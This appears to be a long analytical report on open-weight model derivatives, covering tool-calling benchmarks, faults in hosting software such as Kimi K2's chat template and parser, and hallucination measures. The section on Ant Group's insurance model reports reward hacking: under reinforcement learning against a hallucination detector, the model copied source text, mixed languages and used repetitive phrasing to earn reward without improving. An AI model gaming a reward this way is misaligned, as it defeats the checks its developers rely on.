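Later versions changed more. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the project's software page, lists multi-turn conversations as the main addition in version 3, and web search, memory and format sensitivity in version 4. It also warns that the software counts skipped categories as zero in the overall score. If a tester skips categories for the parent model but not for its derivative, the derivative's improvement can look much larger than it is.

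### What the extra training taught

Much of the early gain was in formatting. In *Small Models, Big Tasks*, Kavathekar and Kumaraguru (2025) fine-tuned each of five models with fewer than four billion parameters on about 55,000 examples of tool calls, then tested them on 5,000 more from the same collection. They also tested the models without fine-tuning, both with instructions alone and with three worked examples in the prompt.

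With instructions alone, 7.34% of DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's outputs were valid JSON. Three worked examples raised the share to 89.38% without any training, and after fine-tuning it reached 99.44%. Fine-tuning improved correctness more, raising the share of completely correct answers from 47% with the worked examples to 81%. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini produced no valid outputs even with examples, but 99.62% were valid after fine-tuning.

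The other three models produced no valid output after the same fine-tuning. Some small models in the study wrote a correct call but then added an unrelated question or other text that made the whole output unreadable. Kavathekar and Kumaraguru suggest constrained decoding, in which software allows the model to produce only text that fits the required format. This would fix the format without changing the weights.

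The gains also shrank outside the original setup. When Kavathekar and Kumaraguru compressed the fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder and ran it on a phone-class chip, only 41% of its outputs were valid, compared with 60% for the model without fine-tuning when it was given three examples. Yet with instructions alone, the model without fine-tuning produced 40% valid outputs on the phone chip and only 7% on the server. Compression is unlikely to explain that improvement. The phone test used only 100 questions, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the software on the two machines handled the model differently.

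Fine-tuners could work quickly partly because they shared data, so an outsider with a new parent model didn't have to start from nothing. Salesforce published a collection of 60,000 checked examples. Lin and colleagues trained on it, as did Kavathekar and Kumaraguru.

Models trained on the same data can also pick up the same faults. Lin and colleagues found that a small xLAM model relied heavily on the names of functions. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced the names with random strings, even though the descriptions still contained everything it needed. A model like this may call a function named "fetch_data" because that name appeared in its training data, even if the function now does something else. They trained Hammer with scrambled names so that it had to rely on the descriptions, and it lost much less accuracy on the same test.

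Lin and colleagues also noticed that training on tool calls made small models worse at recognising when no tool fits. Nearly every example in the data ends in a call, so the models learned to make one. To counter this, the researchers added 7,500 examples with the correct function removed from the list of available functions. More of these examples made the model better at not calling a tool when none fit, but worse at making calls when one did. Overall accuracy was highest when these examples made up about a tenth of the training data.

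### Longer conversations reopened the gap

In version 3 of the leaderboard, a user might ask an agent to move a file, then change her mind, then refer back to "the other one". According to *LoopTool* (2025), after each turn the test compares the state of the simulated system, such as which files are in which folder, with the correct state. It also checks that the agent took the necessary steps.

Some derivatives that scored very well on single requests did very poorly on conversations. In the table of April 3, 2025 that *APIGen-MT* (2025) reproduces, ToolACE-8B scored 87.5% on one set of single requests, about the same as GPT-4o. It scored 7.75% on conversations, where GPT-4o scored 41 to 48%.

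New derivatives soon made up the difference. On conversations, ToolACE's successor reached 37%, watt-tool-70B reached 59%, and Salesforce's xLAM-2-70B reached 75%. xLAM-2-70B also led the table with an overall score of 78.19, six points ahead of the best closed model. The table omits the Llama parents of these derivatives, so it can't show what share of the gap fine-tuning closed. *LoopTool* compares a derivative with its parent, Qwen3-8B, on the same version of the test. The derivative scored 74.93 in November 2025, 8.59 points more than Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had released about six months earlier.

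*APIGen-MT* describes how Salesforce trained xLAM-2 to use tools. Salesforce had GPT-4o, a closed model, act as a customer-service agent while another model played the customer. It gave GPT-4o up to three tries at each task and kept only the conversations that ended with the right changes to the database. It then trained open-weight models to imitate GPT-4o's side of those conversations.

Fine-tuning also raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on τ-bench, which tests customer service for a shop and an airline. The original model completed 38.2% of tasks, and the fine-tuned version, xLAM-2-70B, completed 56.2%. When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, the best closed model in the comparison was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 49.3%. Fine-tuning closed that release-day gap in about nine months. By then OpenAI's o1 had reached 63.9%, so the gap to the best closed model had narrowed from 11.1 points to 7.7.

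Those scores overstate xLAM-2's ability. Salesforce built its training tasks from τ-bench's own functions and company policies, so xLAM-2 trained in the same simulated shop and airline it was tested in. The simulated customers also made mistakes. With simulated customers that checked their own replies, xLAM-2's lead over GPT-4o on the shop tasks fell from 4.3 points to 1.8. Rabanser and colleagues cite a later review that found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

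A newer test gives much less favourable results. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 256 four-task conversations written in the style of real user logs. Users combine several requests, leave out details they mentioned earlier, and drift between giving orders and chatting. A conversation counts as a success only if the model gets all four tasks right. The table gives the percentages for some of the better-known models.

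| Model | One tool needed | Should ask for details | No tool needed | All tasks | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking (closed) | 56.6 | 52.3 | 94.9 | 61.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 60.2 | 39.5 | 78.1 | 54.9 | 11.7 |
| GLM-4.5 (open, general) | 57.8 | 44.5 | 81.3 | 56.1 | 12.1 |
| xLAM-2-70B (derivative) | 64.5 | 28.9 | 64.8 | 48.7 | 7.8 |
| ToolACE-2-8B (derivative) | 62.1 | 34.0 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 7.4 |
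| Hammer2.1-7B (derivative) | 40.2 | 30.5 | 94.9 | 46.9 | 4.7 |

xLAM-2-70B is better than GPT-4o at tasks that need one tool, and worse at everything around them. It often makes a call when it should ask the user for a missing detail or simply talk. Hammer2.1, whose makers had trained the first Hammer to hold back, is the reverse, with a perfectly good score when no tool is needed and a poor one when a tool is. This looks like the trade-off that Lin and colleagues met in 2024. On the 2025 leaderboard, xLAM-2 had beaten GPT-4o on conversations by 27 points.

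Scores for the parent models are again hard to find. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general model of the same size and family as Hammer2.1, got 45.0% of tasks right, so Hammer2.1's advantage from specializing may be only about two points. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and there appears to be no published comparison between a leading open-weight model from 2026 and a derivative trained for tool use. Fine-tuning may improve these newer models less, since their developers now do a lot of this training themselves, but Salesforce's success with conversations in 2025 is a reason not to assume so.

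### Small errors over many calls

An agent that books a trip or closes a month's accounts may need dozens of tool calls. If each call is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting 20 calls right in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To finish 95% of these 20-call jobs without an error, the agent would need to get 99.7% of its calls right.

The share of the gap that a derivative closes depends on whether reliability is measured per call or over a whole job. For example, if a parent model gets 90% of calls right, a derivative 96% and a closed model 99%, the derivative has closed two thirds of the gap per call. Over 20 calls, the parent gets all 20 right 12% of the time, the derivative 44% and the closed model 82%, so the derivative has closed less than half of the gap. The shares in the 2024 table come from single requests, so they would probably be lower for long jobs.

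Errors aren't really independent, but in a rough check against the four-task sessions of Yu and colleagues, assuming independence gives only slightly pessimistic estimates. Gemini 2.0 Thinking got 61.0% of tasks right. If its errors were independent, it would have completed 0.61⁴, or 13.9%, of sessions, and it actually completed 14.5%. For xLAM-2-70B, the same calculation gives 5.6%, and the actual figure was 7.8%.

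Accuracy fell within each session. Gemini got 78% of first tasks right but only 50% of fourth tasks, and xLAM-2 fell from 64% to 37%. Later tasks depend more on what came before, so a long job can be harder than its steps would be separately. Agents can sometimes notice a failed call and try again, though. When Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools time out or return errors, most models coped well. A refund of the wrong amount is more dangerous because nothing in the system reports an error. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation Rabanser and colleagues found on τ-bench.

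### Getting it right every time

τ-bench reports an agent's average success rate and its chance of succeeding in all of several repeated trials, which is calculated in the same way as Pass³ in the coding study by Hamdi and colleagues. On the airline tasks, *APIGen-MT* found that xLAM-2-70B was slightly less likely than Claude to succeed on one try, but more likely to succeed on all five. Fine-tuning may have made it more consistent, although its training used this airline's functions and the task errors mentioned above apply here too.

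Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, ran every task five times. Their measure of outcome consistency for a task is

C = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. The average over all tasks is the model's score. An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to any task without five identical outcomes. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction. Any consistency figure from the first version is therefore out of date.

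Five failures also give an outcome consistency score of 1, so consistency means little without accuracy. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the tracker succeeded 16.7% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.80. Another agent succeeded 50.3% of the time but scored 0.55.

Consistency is still low with the corrected formula, and agents often fail tasks they have shown they can do. They tend to choose similar actions on each run but carry them out in a different order. Many also do worse when someone rewords the instructions, even though they cope well with broken tools. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

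Open-weight models have a chance to catch up because the leading closed models are improving slowly. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because they have fewer ways to attempt a task. A small derivative trained on one company's tools could plausibly match a leading closed model for consistency on those tools. But nobody has yet tested a parent model and its derivative on the same five runs.

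## Why does the same model call tools less reliably on some hosts?

A model's tool calls depend on the software that runs it as well as on its weights. In autumn 2025 an engineer sent 4,000 requests to Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot, running on vLLM, an open-source program that many hosts use to serve models. vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with nearly 1,300 from Moonshot's own service. Fixes to the software raised vLLM's figure to 1,007 without any training.

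### Faults between the weights and the user

The host uses a chat template to put a conversation into the format the model learned in training. The template is a short script that comes with the weights and inserts markers showing who is speaking, which tools are available and where a tool call begins.

A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face found an example in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The standard template offered the model an output channel for tool calls even when the request had no tools attached. In a test that described the functions in ordinary text, removing that channel raised the score on Berkeley's simple Python questions from 1.8% to 36.6%, about as large a gain as fine-tuning gave weak models in 2024. The score for recognising when no tool fits fell from 99.9% to 93.8%, because a model that produces nothing usable gets almost full marks on those questions.

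After the model writes a tool call, a parser extracts the function's name and arguments and passes them to the application. If the parser accepts only one exact format and the model strays from it slightly, the parser discards the call, and it looks to the user as if the model failed to call the tool.

Sampling settings also affect reliability. A model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and the host's software uses those probabilities to pick one at random. The temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely pieces, and top-p rules out the least likely ones. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong settings caused a significant portion of the odd scores that users reported for K2 Thinking, a version of K2 that reasons before it answers. In response, Moonshot enforced a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service.

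Hosts deliberately quantize models, storing each weight with fewer bits (for example, 8 instead of 16), so that the models take up less memory and cost less to run. The loss of accuracy can be negligible. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 and still reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test. Heavier compression can reduce accuracy substantially. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a host, CompactifAI, that advertised highly compressed models as no less accurate than the originals. Its version of gpt-oss-120b scored 36.7% on a mathematics competition where most hosts scored 93.3%.

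### The repair of Kimi K2

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. On July 15, it fixed a template bug that was breaking tool calls in longer conversations, according to its *Kimi K2* model card. The September version, Kimi-K2-0905, still had problems on vLLM. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer found them.

The worst problem was that prompts for Kimi K2 were missing the marker they need at the end to open the assistant's turn. The template adds this marker only when the serving program turns on a certain option. For security, vLLM passes on only the options that a template explicitly declares. Kimi's template accepted this option without declaring it, so vLLM silently dropped it, and the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying. The engineer fixed most of the failures by building the prompts separately and sending them straight to the model.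 Moonshot then declared the option, and the engineer proposed changing vLLM to pass on standard options even when a template doesn't declare them.

Another fault appeared when an earlier message contained a tool call but no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list. The template could handle only plain text, so it copied the list's code into the prompt. Moonshot changed the template to accept both text and lists.

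The parser was also too strict. Kimi K2 should label its calls in the form "functions.search:2", and vLLM's parser found the function's name by splitting the label at the dot. If the conversation included older calls that another system had labelled differently, the model sometimes copied that format and wrote "search:2", which has no dot, so the parser failed and discarded the call. Moonshot's service avoids this by relabelling old calls before passing them to the model, and Moonshot recommends that other hosts do the same. The engineer also proposed a more tolerant parser.

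| Kimi-K2-0905, 4,000 requests | vLLM before repair | vLLM after repair | Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls made | 248 | 1,325 | 1,274 |
| Valid tool calls | 218 | 1,007 | 1,274 |
| Share of calls that were valid | 88% | 76% | 100% |

The repair worked, but the share of valid calls fell because the broken setup had made so few calls that it had few chances to make an invalid one. As a share of the calls that Moonshot's service made, valid calls rose from under 20% to about 79%. The post's "overall success rate" of 99.925% counts every request that ran to completion, whether or not the tool call was right.

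Some of the 318 remaining invalid calls were for tools that were no longer available, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. This error comes from the model itself, and Moonshot's service prevents it with constrained decoding, which restricts the model to tools in the current request. Moonshot's perfect score therefore depends partly on software that is not released with the weights.

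Moonshot published the same final figures in a table dated November 15, 2025, so the repair took at most about ten weeks from the September release, or four months from the first Kimi K2 release. The repair helped only those who downloaded the new template.

### Moonshot's test of other hosts

Those 4,000 requests come from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test of hosts. It checks whether a host calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service does, and whether the calls fit the required format.

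For the first check, precision (P) is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall (R) is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

After the repair, vLLM called a tool on 1,325 requests and Moonshot's service on 1,274, with about 1,086 requests in common. This gives vLLM a precision of 82%, a recall of 85% and an F1 score of 84%. Because sampling is random, Moonshot's own service also averaged only 84% in repeated tests, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80% for this model. The repaired vLLM was thus as good as the original at deciding when to call a tool. Before the repair, vLLM made only 248 calls, so its F1 score could not have been above about 33%.

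The second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose arguments fit the function's declared format. The next table shows schema accuracy for two models that Moonshot tested on the same day in November. By then, K2-0905 had been out for ten weeks and K2 Thinking for less than two weeks.

| Host or program | K2-0905 | K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| Novita | 100% | 96% |
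| DeepInfra | 100% | 87% |
| Chutes | 97% | 83% |
| vLLM | 76% | 87% |
| AtlasCloud | 72% | 96% |
| Together | 72% | 85% |

Ten weeks was enough for some hosts to close the gap, but not for others. Four companies, including AtlasCloud and Together, scored 72 to 73% on the older model. SGLang, another open-source serving program, scored 73%, so these hosts were probably running similar software without Moonshot's constrained decoding. A host's success with one model also did not reliably predict its success with the next, as AtlasCloud and DeepInfra show.

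A deployment can have high schema accuracy and still perform badly. On K2-0905, every tool call from the host Groq was valid, but its F1 score was only 70%. On K2 Thinking, another host, Chutes, called tools too often, on 91% of requests compared with 49% for Moonshot's service.

SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* summarises an earlier, undated table that gives some evidence of change over time. The table used a different formula, so only the rough order is comparable. In it, Chutes and AtlasCloud were both about 49% similar to Moonshot's service, far below most of the others listed. By November, Chutes had moved into the upper group on K2-0905, while AtlasCloud still made many invalid calls. Nebius was 70% similar in the early table and failed in November, with an F1 score of 51%.

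### Uneven hosting of gpt-oss

Scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also varied by host in August 2025. Willison reports tests by Artificial Analysis in which six hosts scored 93.3% on a mathematics competition, Groq 86.7%, Amazon 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure 80.0%. Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed this within about ten days of the model's release. By August 20, Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%, but Amazon had fallen to 80.0%.

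gpt-oss can call a tool in the middle of its reasoning. Kundel (2025) explains in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* that the model must then get that reasoning back along with the tool's result, until it reaches a final answer. If a host leaves the reasoning out, the model has to continue without its earlier thinking. Kundel, who works at OpenAI, published a quick test that hosts can use to catch major errors of this kind.

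OpenAI's own scores may have been too low as well. Fireworks AI says gpt-oss did 5 to 10% better on tool-calling benchmarks than OpenAI had reported, after Fireworks fixed a bug in how its software prepared prompts. Fireworks sells hosting, so it benefits from this result, and it acknowledges that differences in test setup could explain the higher scores.

More than a year later, some hosts still lag. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* scores each host as a percentage of a reference deployment's score on a mix of tool calls, hard exam questions and long documents. In autumn 2026 most hosts were between 90% and 104%, but Together was at 81% and Google at 78%. Amazon had caught up completely. A few weeks earlier, Google and Together were also last, at 72% and 77%. Their improvement may not be real, since nearly every host's score rose when Artificial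 Analysis introduced a new version of its index.

Together was among the top hosts on mathematics in August 2025. Either its service has got worse since, or it already had faults that a mathematics test couldn't reveal.

### Fixing hosts before release

Customers can avoid some of these faults by changing hosts. OpenRouter's *New models and precision tool calling endpoints* (2025) announced an option that sends requests to hosts with better tool-calling records, initially for five open-weight models including Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b.

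To prevent these faults, Moonshot released a broader verifier with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. It first checks whether a host enforces the right sampling settings, then tests reading text in images, interpreting images, long mathematics answers, tool calls and coding. Moonshot included the mathematics test because long answers reveal damage from quantization that may not show in short ones. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also began giving hosts early access to its models.

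Kimi K3 benefited from work that began before its release. On July 22, 2026, five days before the weights came out, vLLM (2026) reported that it was already working on the tool-call parsers with Moonshot and the chip makers, and that selected partners were testing the code. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) confirms support for tool calling on release day.

Eleven days later, two of the main hosts showed no measurable difference in tool-call errors. Wang (2026), in *Moonshot vs Fireworks for Kimi K3 frontend agents*, ran a web-design task 60 times on each host, and 96% of tool calls finished without an error on both. The data are still consistent with a difference of about two percentage points either way. By autumn, all 11 hosts that Artificial Analysis tested scored 95 to 101% of the reference. For Moonshot's flagship, a delay of up to ten weeks had shrunk to almost nothing in a year. Less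 prominent models may not get as much help.

### Faults the tests miss

A call can fit the schema and still be wrong. If the user wants a hotel in Sydney and the model books one in Perth, the verifier counts the call as valid. The F1 score doesn't reflect this error either, because it only measures whether the model made a call.

Rare failures are hard to distinguish from random variation in test scores. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports that Kimi K2.5 occasionally stopped mid-reasoning, before it reached the tool call. This happened on roughly 1% of affected requests. That failure rate would barely change an F1 score, but it would interrupt 18% of jobs that make 20 independent calls. Fireworks also saw unstable outputs when K2.5 combined reasoning with tool calls, and notes that Moonshot's tool-call test ran only with reasoning switched off.

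Heavy traffic can cause failures that don't appear in tests run under light traffic. When K2.5 launched, an overloaded part of Fireworks' system returned empty replies marked as successful, so customers' software didn't retry the requests.

Quantization is particularly hard for outsiders to detect. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that the available methods require a correct copy of the model to compare against, knowledge of the host's software and control over settings that many hosts don't expose. A host could also tune its system to the verifier, since half of the test questions are public, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*.

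### Separating the model from the host

Bad hosting makes open-weight models look worse in comparisons with closed ones. Suppose a closed model completes 90% of tasks and a well-hosted open-weight model completes 80%. On a host that delivers only 78% of that performance, the open-weight model would complete about 62%, and the gap would grow from 10 percentage points to 28.

Real differences between hosts can be larger than this. Epoch AI ran the same science questions on several hosts and found that the choice of host was the biggest source of variation in its results. The Decoder reports that Z.ai's GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on Together and on Fireworks' own service, but below 40% on two others. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers, so some of that difference comes from overloaded hosts rather than bad output. It also found that hosts served newer models noticeably worse than established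 ones, so early comparisons are the most likely to exaggerate the gap. A later derivative can also look better than it is when compared with its parent model's early scores.

CAISI avoids the problem by running the weights itself and checking its setup against the developer's published scores, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. This is the right way to judge the weights because it measures what the model can do when run well, but a customer on a poor host will get worse results. The check can also miss faults in tool calling. The two tests CAISI reproduced for GLM-5.2 consist of science and mathematics questions, so a system could match the published scores on both even if its parser was discarding tool calls. Reproducing a published tool-use score as well would help catch this.

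## Does fine-tuning after release reduce hallucination?

A model can make a false statement by straying from a text it was given, or by guessing when it doesn't know the answer. Fine-tuning can greatly reduce the first kind of error. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, cut the share of a model's summaries with unsupported claims from 2.8% to 0.6%, although they trained it with the same detector that scores the test. On questions answered from memory, the largest measured improvements have come from developers' new releases. Some fine-tuned models hallucinate more than the versions their developers published.

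### Two measures

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, tests for the first kind of error. It gives a model an article and asks for a summary that uses only what the article contains. A separate program, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1 for how well the article supports it. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, so it also publishes an answer rate, which would show if a model was refusing the hard ones.

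Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests for the second kind. Models answer questions on subjects such as law, health and software with no text to consult. The hallucination rate on this test is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. Right answers don't appear in the formula, so people can easily misread the rate. Suppose two models each face 100 questions:

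| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 35 |
| Wrong | 40 | 13 |
| Abstained | 10 | 52 |
| Hallucination rate | 40/50 = 80% | 13/65 = 20% |
| Net score (right minus wrong) | 10 | 22 |

Model B gives 15 fewer right answers than Model A but 27 fewer wrong ones, so it has a far lower hallucination rate and a higher net score, which Artificial Analysis uses for its main ranking. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does at least 15/27, or about 56%, as much harm as a right answer does good. That is true for a pharmacist checking doses, but someone brainstorming for a pub quiz might prefer A.

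A very low hallucination rate can also mean that a model hardly ever answers. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. In the March results, models with one to two billion parameters got only 4 to 7% of the questions right. A model that small doesn't know most of the answers, so it can reach 1% only by declining to answer nearly all of those questions.

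### Where the leading models stand

When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. By December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 67 on a version of the test with the easiest questions removed. It got 79% of the questions right, so it must have got about 12% wrong and left about 9% unanswered. That makes its hallucination rate roughly 57%, because the rate counts only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4%. Despite its much higher rate, Fable would give users a false answer to only about one question in eight.

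The next table compares open-weight and closed models on the earlier version of the test. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the other two in the row.

| Model | Results from 2026 | Right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (closed) | March | 56% | about 90% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | March | 55% | about 50% | 33 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (open-weight) | April | about 23% | 25% | 4 |
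| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | April | 33% | 39% | 6 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July | 46% | 51% | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | September | 67% | about 73% | 43 |

Open-weight models do not consistently hallucinate more than closed ones. In April, Artificial Analysis found that MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, had the third-lowest hallucination rate of any model, after two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20. Kimi K2.6's rate was 39%, close to Claude Opus 4.7's 36%. Open-weight models trail on the net score mainly because they know less. They also vary a lot. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a net score of −10 and found that it hallucinated much more than MiMo or Kimi.

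The net scores give a rough estimate of lag under the stricter of the two rules Epoch AI applied to general capability. Kimi K3 scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) but lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026), so it was about five months behind when Moonshot published the weights in late July. That lag is within the range for general capability. By September the best closed model had reached 44, so the moving gap was 26 points.

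In late 2025, the flagship closed models did badly on Vectara's new test of hallucination in summaries, which was harder than the one it replaced. It used more than 7,700 articles, including long technical and legal documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small closed model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and IBM's Granite 4 were close behind. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. The open-weight DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b were also above 10%. These five models all reason at length before they answer, so reasoning seems to matter more on this test than whether the weights are open.

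### How training can make hallucination worse

Fine-tuning a model on new facts to make it more truthful can have the opposite effect. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2, an older Google model. They identified which facts the model could already recall, then varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data. The model learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and as it did, it got more questions wrong that it could previously answer. One likely reason is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches the model to give answers that its earlier training doesn't support, and this carries over to other questions. Stopping the training early avoided most of the harm.

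Training can also teach a model to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks do this by giving one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and an abstention. A guess then costs nothing. Now suppose that a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it on average

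*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, the model should always answer. With a penalty of one point, as in the net score above, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three points, when it is more than 75% sure. Fine-tuning that rewards only right answers sets the penalty to zero, and may remove any caution the developer trained into the model.

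The penalty also makes the model withhold some right answers. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of ten questions, and six of the answers are right. If it abstains on all ten, its users avoid four wrong answers but lose six right ones. A fine-tuner can do better only by making the model more confident in the six right answers than in the four wrong ones, so that it abstains only on the four.

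Developers can change how readily a model abstains from answering without changing what it knows. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro got almost the same share of questions right, but the hallucination rate fell from about 90% to about 50% in three months. Google had the original training data and far more computing power than most fine-tuners, but outsiders working on an open-weight model may be able to get some of the same improvement by training it to abstain better.

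### Ant Group's insurance model

Zhu and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, wanted a model that would not invent insurance terms. They started from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-32B and trained it first on examples, then with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program rewards the good ones. They based part of the reward on HHEM, Vectara's hallucination detector.

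The model repeatedly earned the reward without improving. It first copied the source text word for word, which can't introduce an unsupported claim. After the team penalised copying, the model mixed Chinese with English, which the check for overlapping text didn't catch. After the team penalised that too, the model began using repetitive sentence patterns, and the team had to add another penalty.

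The finished model had a hallucination rate of 0.6% on Vectara's test, compared with 2.8% for Qwen3-32B. Its average on general benchmarks fell slightly, from 79.25 to 78.70, with the larger losses in coding and graduate-level science. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* from August 12, 2025 lists an Ant Group model called Finix-S1-32B with the same 0.6% rate. Finix is probably the same model under another name, since AntTech's *How Reinforcement Learning Cuts Hallucinations in Large Language Models* credits the insurance team with Ant's first place. Finix summarised 99.8% of the articles, so refusals don't explain its low rate.

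If fine-tuning did reduce hallucination here, it took at most three and a half months. Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April 2025, and Vectara had no Ant Group model at the top of its list on April 29. The best closed model that day was Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a hallucination rate of 0.7%. No closed model had beaten that rate by August, so Ant's model closed both the release-day gap and the moving gap.

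Several facts weaken this result. The team rewarded the model for scoring well on the detector that Vectara uses to grade it, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the detector misses. They also trained it on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news stories, and Vectara took most of its test articles from the same collection. The lead over Google was only about one summary, since Vectara tested 831 articles and 0.6% of those is about five bad summaries, while 0.7% is about six. The drop from 2.8%, or about 23 bad summaries, is too large to be luck.

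A blind comparison on real customer questions gives a better idea of the benefit. Zhu and colleagues compared their larger model, INS-S1-235B, with an ordinary Qwen3-235B after giving both the same kind of final training for Ant's insurance assistant. INS-S1-235B's answers were factual 92.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for Qwen3, which means 28% fewer errors. The reduction on Vectara's test was 79%, but the two results aren't directly comparable because they come from models of different sizes and the ordinary Qwen3 had already had some business training. Still, 28% is probably nearer to what a company should expect from training like this.

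In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on worked examples of answering from retrieved documents, without using Vectara's detector as a reward. Some examples covered general skills, such as declining when the evidence is missing or finding the relevant passage among misleading ones. Others came from insurance FAQs. Another model checked whether each answer matched its source. If it did, the example was used to train Qwen3-14B to answer, and otherwise to refuse.

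| Training for Qwen3-14B | Factuality score |
|---|---|
| None | 74.8 |
| General skills | 81.3 |
| Insurance examples | 85.0 |
| Both | 88.4 |

The insurance examples alone helped more than the general skills alone, so someone fine-tuning a model for a narrow purpose can gain a lot from material that a general developer has no reason to collect. Much of that gain might disappear in another field.

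Zhu and colleagues say in their abstract that they are releasing their insurance test, but they don't mention releasing the weights. If Ant keeps the weights, the experiment shows how quickly outsiders can reduce this kind of error, but not that the improvement has spread.

### Other versions on the same test

Vectara's August 2025 list includes other models with a common origin. In each row of the table, the first model comes from the original developer and the second from another organisation. The average summary length is in brackets.

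| Developer's version | Outside version |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct: 9.5% (98 words) | Intel's Neural Chat: 2.6% (61 words) |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct: 4.7% (92 words) | Microsoft's WizardLM-2: 11.7% (141 words) |
| DeepSeek R1-0528: 7.7% (139 words) | TNG's R1T2 Chimera: 5.5% (79 words) |

In the first two rows, the developer and the outside organisation each trained the same family of base model in their own way, so the outside model isn't a corrected version of the developer's. TNG, a German consultancy, made the Chimera without further training, by combining the weights of R1-0528 with those of two other DeepSeek models. It appeared on the list within 11 weeks of R1-0528's release.

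In every row, the model with the lower rate also wrote shorter summaries, which have less room for false claims. Dividing each rate by summary length is a crude way to adjust for this. After this adjustment, Neural Chat's rate is still less than half that of Mistral's version, and WizardLM-2's is still higher than Mixtral's. The Chimera loses its advantage, at 7.0% per 100 words compared with 5.5% for R1-0528. This concern about length does not apply to Ant's model, whose summaries were slightly longer than Qwen3-32B's.

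Neural Chat also shows how much a ranking can depend on the detector. In early 2024, Intel's *Do Smaller Models Hallucinate More?* reported that this open-weight derivative had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's list, 2.8%, ahead of the closed model GPT-4 at 3%. Vectara later improved its detector, which reversed the order. On the August 2025 list, Neural Chat is at 2.6% and GPT-4 at 1.8%.

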